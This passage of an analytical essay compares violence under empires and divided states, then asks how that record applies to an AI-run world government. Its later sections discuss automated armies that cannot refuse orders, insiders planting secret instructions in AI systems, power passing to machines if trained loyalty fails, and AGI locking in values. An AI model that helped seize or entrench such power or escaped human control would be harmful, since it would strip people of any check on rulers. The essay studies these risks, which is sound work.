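Population size may also explain some of the decline. Popular Science's *Why societies experience cycles of violence and peace* describes work by the anthropologist Dean Falk, who found that a society's war deaths depended on its population rather than on whether it had a state. Larger populations lost more people but a smaller share. To use invented numbers, a society with 1,000 times as many people as another and 250 times as many war deaths would have a quarter of the death rate, even if its people and rulers were no more peaceful. A smaller share of them may live near the fighting.

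### Kemp: empires preyed on their subjects

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risk of social collapse, argues nearly the opposite. He calls states and empires "Goliaths", meaning hierarchies that one group dominates through violence. He argues that they grew where rulers had grain or other wealth that was easy to seize, weapons they could monopolise, and "caged land", which people could not easily leave. Morris also thinks early states grew because the losers could not leave, but he emphasises the order that followed, while Kemp emphasises the exploitation.

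Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp compiled the lifespans of about 300 states over five thousand years. The risk that a state would end rose for its first two centuries and then stayed high. The Tyee (2025) gives an average lifespan of 326 years for all states but 155 for empires larger than a million square kilometres. The average for these large empires is only slightly longer than the roughly 140 years that even a fairly effective Roman peace might have needed to make up for the deaths in Caesar's conquest of Gaul.

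These lifespans show when states ended, but not whether their subjects were better off afterwards. Kemp relies on other evidence for that, including the changes in height around Rome's fall. In Mycenaean Greece, kings were 6 cm taller than peasants, and men's heights across the eastern Mediterranean increased after the Bronze Age kingdoms fell. He also cites a review of 28 premodern states, from Roman times to 1947, in which wealth inequality averaged more than three-quarters of the maximum possible without starving the poor. Collapse often reduced that inequality.

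His modern example is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. Over the next decade, he told Wismayer, maternal deaths fell by 30 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent, and Kemp says the country improved faster than its stable neighbours. But war and famine killed perhaps 200,000 or more Somalis in the first two years, and the later averages cover only survivors. The same problem affects average heights after ancient collapses. When many people die, the survivors may have more land and higher wages, as Europeans did after the Black Death. Kemp acknowledges this, and he expects a collapse today to be far worse than past ones because of nuclear weapons and because people now depend on states for much more.

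### Where they disagree

Some of the dispute is about facts. Kemp thinks life before states was much less violent than Morris does. He cites a survey of almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 Old Stone Age sites, which found only one case of mass conflict, at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan. The survey is evidence against constant large-scale war, but it averages only about seven skeletons a site, so small raids would be easy to miss.

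They also differ over how many people died when empires fell. Kemp argues that writers mistake migration for death. The population of the city of Rome fell by about 97 percent, for example, but many residents moved away after the free grain stopped. In Syria's recent civil war, about twenty times as many people fled as died. But refugees in a famine may die later, elsewhere.

The rest of the dispute is over which harms to count, and better skeletal evidence would not settle that. Suppose an empire conquers a province of 30,000 people. Violent deaths fall from 40 a year to 15, but disease in its new towns kills 50 more people a year, and the conquerors enslave 3,000. Morris and Kemp could both be correct if Morris said that violence had fallen by more than half and Kemp said that more people were dying and a tenth had lost their freedom.

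On the evidence so far, Morris is probably right that effective states reduced everyday violence, but the Middle East's lowest rates of violence and Europe's long decline both came while those regions were politically divided. Kemp is right that safety from murder could coexist with slavery and poor health. His claim that collapse often helped ordinary people is less secure, because it depends heavily on how the survivors fared.

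### Do dominant powers keep the peace?

Morris extends his argument to hegemons, which he calls "globocops". According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *War! What Is It Good For?*, they keep the peace by deterring others from breaking it. *Why They Fought*, another review of the book, says he gives this role to Britain in the nineteenth century and to the United States after the Second World War.

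Many theorists of international politics expect weaker states to combine against any power that threatens to dominate them. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), the political scientist William Wohlforth and eight co-authors, including Hui, tested this against eight international systems covering more than 2,000 years, among them ancient Assyria, the Roman Mediterranean and China's Warring States. They found no general tendency towards balance, and dominance by one power was about as common as a balance among several, because threatened states, like Qin's rivals, often failed to act together. Dominance more often failed to take hold or ended because a conqueror could not govern everything he had won, or because strong new states appeared at the edge of the system.

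Modern Europe, where no conqueror lasted, is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens. But the study doesn't show whether people were safer under a dominant power, because it measured the distribution of power, not deaths.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller came closer to that question in *Only the Dead* (2019), which examines wars since 1815. He found that international orders, such as the agreement among Europe's great powers after Napoleon or the American-led alliance in the Cold War, reduced fighting among their members but could increase conflict with states outside, especially when two orders competed. This fits the Cold War well, since the United States and the Soviet Union each kept peace among most of their allies but armed opposite sides in Asia and Africa. But there have been only a handful of such orders in two centuries, and not all of them were run by a dominant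 state.

Braumoeller also found no sign that wars had become less deadly once they started. The low death rates of recent decades are weaker evidence for Morris than they seem, because the largest wars are rare. If a war as deadly as the Second World War came at random once a century on average, the chance of going eighty years without one would still be about 45 percent.

### Why the cause remains uncertain

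A review in Times Higher Education faults Morris for treating things that happened together as cause and effect. The same criticism applies to most comparisons of empires, including those that support Kemp. Baten and colleagues say that their study can't establish a cause.

There are few independent cases. European states borrowed torture from Roman law, and Korea and Vietnam took execution by slicing from China. When states copy each other, ten countries that share a cruel practice may amount to only one piece of evidence. The best-known empires are also unusual, since historians write more about Rome than about the many conquerors whose states lasted ten years.

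Other conditions can affect both unity and suffering. The steppe probably helped to unify China, and invaders from the steppe made some of China's wars so deadly. Trade may make people richer, better able to pay for courts and less willing to tolerate feuds, whatever the number of states. Culture may matter too. *Messy versus Tidy*, a review of Kemp in the Dublin Review of Books, discusses one example, the contrast between China's clans and Europe's self-governing bodies.

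Empires also tend to begin at violent times, which makes them look better at reducing violence than they are. Suppose the violent death rate in a region swings between 50 and 150 per 100,000 a year and averages 100. A conqueror is most likely to win in a violent decade, because his own wars add to the violence. If the rate then drifts back from 150 to 100, violence has fallen by a third even if his rule did nothing to reduce it. The killings in Dorset just before the Roman conquest and Japan's long civil war before the Tokugawa could both make the new rulers' effect look larger than it was, though Japan's two centuries of peace lasted too long to be only a return to normal.

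The winners wrote most of the records. Egypt and the Hittite Empire, its rival to the north, made peace in 1259 BCE, and copies of the treaty survive from both sides. Kemp points out that each side's preamble has the other side begging for peace. Historians have only one side's version of most ancient conquests. Later rulers also had reasons to exaggerate the chaos before them. Scribes of Egypt's Middle Kingdom described the collapse of the Old Kingdom as a catastrophe, but they spent more time complaining that the poor had become rich than describing civil war.

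Comparisons within a single state avoid some of these problems and supply the best causal evidence in the seven cases. Finley and Koyama compared Jewish communities under different lords in one empire, and Xue and Koyama compared Chinese prefectures before and after an inquisition. But their results concern disputed authority and repression, and nobody can run the same test on unification itself.

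Finally, every empire had lands beyond its control. Prospect's *Book review* of Morris argues that empires keep the peace at home by pushing war to their borders. In the Bronze Age, Mesopotamian kings fought along their eastern borders, where the skeletons with injuries are concentrated. Some people also found refuge outside the empires, and foreign pressure helped to end slicing in China and the ban on Christianity in Japan. Historians who compare a united region with a divided one are therefore comparing two parts of a divided world.

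## How far the record applies to a singleton run with AI

A singleton would have no lands beyond its control, unlike every empire in the seven cases. AI could also remove other limits on rulers. Past rulers needed soldiers and taxpayers, they grew old and died, and news from distant provinces reached them late or not at all. These limits often restrained cruel rulers, but they sometimes hindered humane ones too.

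### Rivals and refuges

Foreign pressure helped to end several of the cruelties in the seven cases, and a singleton would face none. AI also changes how rivals might disappear. Rome fought for three centuries to get rid of its main competitors, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how one country could outgrow the others. Suppose automated research makes growth speed up, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), and one country is a single unit of time ahead of the rest. The leader's economy is then e^(2*t* + 1) times as large as a follower's, which is 2.7 times at the start, 20 times at *t* = 1 and nearly 150 times at *t* = 2, even though both countries follow the same path. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 2.7.

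People under a singleton could still move around inside it. The Cato Institute's essay against world government admits that such a government might open borders that nation-states now close, letting people choose between provinces with different laws. But moving would not help anyone escape a rule that applied everywhere. In Tokugawa Japan, peasants could leave a domain with high taxes, but Christians could not escape a ban that the shogun enforced in every domain. The Cato essay also warns that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises, so the differences between provinces might shrink.

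A divided world with AI might lose these checks too. North Korea has survived for decades beside a much richer rival, and a regime with automated border guards and police would be even harder to leave or overthrow. A singleton with AI should therefore be compared with rival states that also have AI, not with those of the past.

### People who can refuse

Even a dictator depends on supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and they may abandon him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an automated army and police force could end this dependence by following every order. In August 1991, hardliners who wanted to reverse Gorbachev's reforms sent tanks into Moscow, but key units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov is credited with persuading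 his submarine's captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow this kind of disobedience.

Disobedience has never been a reliable check on cruelty. Hungarian police helped deport Jews in 1944, and most people who receive cruel orders seem to carry them out. But refusals mattered most when a regime was close to falling, and an automated army might keep such a regime in power at those moments.

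Governments have also needed their people's money and work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. The paper's main precedent for a state without this need is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and can buy the loyalty of its army and elite while taxing ordinary people little. If AI did most of the work and guarded the government, every state could be in that position.

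*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on their citizens while giving them little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that people could lose their say in government without becoming poor, and that institutions that existed before a windfall can survive it.

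AI would also change the motives for cruelty. Atlantic planters wanted people to grow sugar, and Leopold's agents wanted people to collect rubber. A ruler with enough robots would not need people for such work. But people's usefulness also protected them. Medieval rulers defended Jews whose taxes they collected, and totalitarian states that killed too many people ran short of workers. A ruler who needs nobody's labour has less reason to enslave people, but also less reason to keep them alive.

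Automated forces might be easier to steal than human ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists who might seize them: hackers, insiders who plant secret instructions, the companies that build the systems, and politicians already in office. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that a gradual build-up of power by those in office is more plausible than a coup, and that a ruler who relies on AI comes to depend on the systems and their suppliers. Starting from a democracy would not remove the danger. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across different kinds of government and found that features which help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and weak oversight, did not depend on the type of regime or require very advanced or accurate AI.

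*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It gives two reasons. Rulers cannot frighten a machine into obedience, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, and AI will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The point about fear is a good one, because terror has been the usual way to control officials. But loyalty could come from training instead, and if the training failed, power might pass to the machines rather than back to the public. Angry citizens would be a serious threat mainly if the police might refuse to fire on them.

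### What the capital knows

Mao's government took grain from starving provinces in 1959 partly because it relied on old quotas and false harvest reports. A system that measured harvests directly and sent grain where people needed it could have saved many lives. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests AI might improve record-keeping and coordination and reduce corruption, though this depends on whether AI mainly helps human overseers or replaces them.

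Better information helps only if the ruler wants to use it. In 1876, British officials in India knew about the drought and had railways and the telegraph, which had already removed much of the problem of distance. They still put saving money first, and millions of people died.

Central governments' ignorance has also protected people. Japan's hidden Christians survived partly because inspectors did not look closely. A reliable lie detector would have exposed them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that governments already use AI for video surveillance and that researchers are testing it for lie detection.

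### Rulers who never die

Stalin's death kept mass terror from returning, and Tsunayoshi's successor repealed his animal laws almost at once. In the Forethought essay on persistence, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, leaving no cautious successors and no officials who privately feared the next purge.

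A ruler who accepted death could still design the people who came after him. Most future minds might be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents or governments might one day choose children's preferences too. MacAskill points out that a dictator whose subjects were designed to support him would not need surveillance or terror, because nobody would want to rebel. Past regimes were much better at controlling what people did than what they believed, so the history of resistance would be a poor guide to such a society.

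None of this technology has to exist on the day a government takes power. MacAskill calls the gradual route "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. After ten such steps they would have ruled for 10,230 years. If each step had a 10 percent chance of failing, their chance of getting that far would be only about 35 percent. If the chance of failure halved each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, their chance would be about 81 percent, and adding more steps would hardly lower it. The argument therefore works only if rulers become safer at least roughly as fast as their plans get longer, which past dynasties did not manage.

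### A constitution that enforces itself

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could keep a set of values in force without an immortal ruler. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power first writes down the rules it wants to keep, which could be very complex. It then trains an AGI to understand these rules and aim to enforce them. Next, it either puts the AGI in charge of the country or builds every military and police robot to obey the rules and consult the AGI when they are unclear. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places to protect it from accidents. Because the working copy will learn and change, the government regularly loads an original copy to check whether the working one still has the same goals.

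MacAskill compares this to letting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton interpret the American Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. But Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank, and neither considered whether a computer program could have rights. An original copy might answer new questions consistently, but its authors might not have liked the answers.

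In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also points out that software changes and decays in practice even though it can be copied forever, and he doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that learning never touches. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

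MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not mean change will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Part of Hanson's objection also does not apply to stored copies. Firms and nations change because new people join them, and software changes because programmers edit it, but a stored copy can stay as it is. Keeping the working system useful in a changing world without changing its goals is harder, and nobody has shown that this is possible over centuries.

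### Would a world government decay?

A government could keep its goals and still get worse at pursuing them. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks which systems improve with age and which decline. Biospheres and industries with many firms tend to keep improving, while individual organisms, old firms, large computer programs, legal systems and empires tend to decline. In software, each new feature makes the parts depend more on one another, so later changes get harder until someone replaces the whole program. Laws become tangled similarly, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as Justinian did. Hanson later added a study by Kemp and three colleagues which found that premodern states also became more fragile with age.

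A singleton resembles a single program more than an industry, and it would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson does not claim to know that it would decay, and he suggests that keeping global institutions simple and modular might help prevent decay. MacAskill expects AI to predict disasters and prevent leaders' mistakes, and he thinks new inventions will stop destabilizing governments once people have discovered nearly everything. AI might also be good at untangling old laws.

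Even if Hanson is right, decay would be a poor safeguard for people living under a world state. The Tang and Ming collapses killed millions, and a collapsing world state would have no neighbours with spare food or working armies. It might also take a very long time to collapse. If AI reduced the yearly risk of collapse to a hundredth of what large empires faced, the average lifespan would rise from 155 years to 15,500.

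### What the same powers could prevent

Automated armies could make peace more complete than it was under Rome or China. Both empires ended wars between states but then suffered wars between their own generals. The Tang general An Lushan would have had no troops to rebel with if his army had been unable to follow an ambitious commander, as long as nobody could take over the system controlling it.

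AI could also make a ban work almost everywhere. Chinese families could hide footbinding indoors, and most slave ships got past the British patrols. A world government with good surveillance would have had neither problem. Such a government could also stop races in which the least careful country wins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that states willing to ignore safety or ethical limits may grow faster, and that others may lower their standards to keep up. Other benefits, according to Hanson, are common technical standards, freer trade and migration, and action on global warming.

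Rival states might get some of these benefits without uniting. Britain struggled to enforce its slave-trade treaties, but with AI, two countries might be able to prove to each other that their armies would obey a treaty. Such a treaty could also bind them forever, even if both came to regret it, so it could be another route to lock-in.

Bostrom's best-known argument for global governance concerns dangers that treaties might be too weak to control. In his thought experiment, which Hanson quotes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs needed rare materials and large factories, but nobody could be sure of that in advance. Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation unless governments become much better at stopping people before they act and at governing globally.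 If he is right, that is a strong reason to want surveillance and a world authority. He does not say it outweighs every other reason, and he recognises the danger of tyranny.

None of the seven cases can test this argument, because no premodern war could have killed everyone. Comparing deaths in divided Europe with deaths in united China therefore leaves out what may now be the worst risk of division.

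The Cato Institute's essay replies that a few major powers can solve most global problems together. It cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the pollution damaging the ozone layer. The protocol worked, but it concerned chemicals that a limited number of companies made in factories. A weapon that anyone could make at home would be much harder to control, although vaccines or other defences might deal with some such weapons without constant surveillance.

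The essay's other reply is that caution applies to governments too. It considers a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and puts the risk over a century at 37 percent. That is the chance of escaping dictatorship; the risk is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, so the essay understates its own case. The surveillance that Bostrom thinks might save civilisation would also help a dictator stay in power.

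### Ten states or one

Suppose that each of ten states with equal populations adopts a cruel practice with probability 0.3, independently of the others. On average, 30 percent of people will live under it. The average is the same if a single state rules everyone and adopts the practice with probability 0.3, but then either everyone lives under it or no one does.

| | One state | Ten independent states |
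|---|---|---|
| Average share of people under the practice | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that everyone is under it | 30% | About 6 in a million |
| Chance that nobody is under it | 70% | About 3% |

With ten states, some people will almost certainly suffer and others will almost certainly be spared. Someone who cares only about the average amount of suffering has no reason to prefer either ten states or a single world power, but someone who thinks that one free society can help to change the others should prefer ten states.

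The figure of 6 in a million depends on the states deciding separately, but real states copied each other. Suppose there is one chance in ten that all of them follow a single example, much as courts across Europe adopted torture along with Roman law. The chance that everyone lives under the practice then rises to about 3 percent, roughly 5,000 times as high.

Competition could raise the risk further. If the practice makes a state so strong that the others must adopt it or be conquered, one adopter is enough to spread it to all of them. If each of the ten states independently has a 30 percent chance of adopting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent, so everyone would probably end up under it. A single state without rivals would still have only a 30 percent chance of adopting it. If the practice weakens a state, competition will tend to eliminate it. Judicial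 torture made little difference to a state's power, while slave-grown sugar brought in money that rivals wanted.

How long a cruel practice lasts can matter more than how likely a state is to adopt it. A practice with a 1 percent chance of abolition each year lasts 100 years on average, and one with a 0.01 percent chance lasts 10,000. Suppose an ordinary state has the higher chance of abolition, an entrenched singleton has the lower one, and each has a 30 percent chance of adopting the practice. The expected time under the practice is then 30 years in the ordinary state and 3,000 years in the singleton. The singleton's chance of adopting it would have to be as low as 0.3 percent to bring its expected time down to 30 years.

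Entrenchment would protect good laws too. Suppose an ordinary state that has abolished the practice has a 0.4 percent chance each year of bringing it back, and the singleton has a 0.004 percent chance. Over the long run, both would spend about 29 percent of their years with the practice in force. But a ban would last 250 years on average in the ordinary state and 25,000 in the singleton. The laws a singleton started with would therefore matter greatly to people living in its first few thousand years.

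### Agreements, machine values and digital minds

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two routes to a global government. One country or coalition could become stronger than all the others combined, or the major powers could agree to unite to manage new technology. The empires in the seven cases mostly grew by conquest, so they offer little evidence about the second route. Federations are a closer comparison. The American states united by agreement in the 1780s, and one of their compromises was a clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. A world constitution might also have to protect some cruelties to win every major power's consent, and AI enforcement could make those protections last. But the American states united partly against foreign threats, and a union of the whole world would have no foreign powers to unite against.

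Values written into machines have even less precedent. Scriptures and law codes have survived for centuries because people could copy them unchanged, and Zhu Xi's commentaries stayed in China's examinations for almost six hundred years. But people had to interpret these texts and could stop using them, as the Qing reformers did in 1905.

Digital minds, if they can suffer, would be unlike any earlier victims, because an owner could copy one a million times, run it faster than a human brain and restore it after it stopped working. A cruel ruler could always make more victims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the position of digital minds could resemble that of factory-farmed chickens. Breeders have made meat chickens grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s, and farms slaughter more than 70 billion a year. Companies might likewise design digital minds to work as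 hard as possible and to say that they like it.

Factory farming spread through a world of many states, where competition kept prices low. Division also allowed some states to reform early. Switzerland, for example, got rid of battery cages for hens two decades before the European Union banned them. But farmers elsewhere could still sell cheaper eggs. A worldwide rule would have prevented this, an advantage it would have shared with a worldwide ban on the slave trade.

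Writers on astronomical suffering have drawn two main lessons from history. Althaus and Baumann emphasise the danger from dictators' personalities, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide emphasises the danger from indifference, as in slavery. The seven cases support the second lesson more. The Atlantic slave trade continued under dozens of rulers with different personalities, while the worst killing under Hitler, Stalin and Mao lasted a few years at a time. But death or defeat stopped those dictators, and a world dictator with AI might not face either.

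Threats are a third source of danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a blackmailer could threaten to torture a simulated copy of someone's child, or any digital minds the victim cared about. Leopold's agents in the Congo held people hostage for a similar purpose. A secure singleton would have no rival to blackmail, so unification should reduce this danger. Criminals and rebels inside it could still make such threats.

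### How much of the record carries over

People who think the record applies can argue that human beings would build the singleton and choose its first laws. People have behaved similarly under very different technologies. Roman and American slaveholders, for example, both used the law to protect their property. Better ships, railways and telegraphs gave rulers more power without making them care about everyone they ruled. The record also shows that persuading people in power can limit cruelty, even without a foreign rival. Christian beliefs probably led Constantine to abolish crucifixion, and members of Parliament kept voting for the antislavery patrols out of conviction. A singleton whose leaders still listened to argument could change for similar reasons.

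The opposing argument is that every government in the record needed human help, had mortal leaders and shared the world with people it did not control. AI might remove all three limits at once. Historians already struggle to separate the causes of change in societies where these limits varied only a little, so they cannot estimate what would happen without them. Persuasion might also fail if the people in charge were copies of one dictator or if an AGI had orders never to change the rules.

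The first argument is more convincing about how cruelty begins, because profit, fear and indifference would still be possible motives under a singleton, and the victims might again be those with the least power to object. The second is more convincing about how long cruelty would last. European courts used judicial torture for about five hundred years, but during that time dozens of rulers died, books crossed borders and judges found other ways to convict people. That figure is not a reliable estimate of how long a cruel practice would last under a government in which none of those things could happen.
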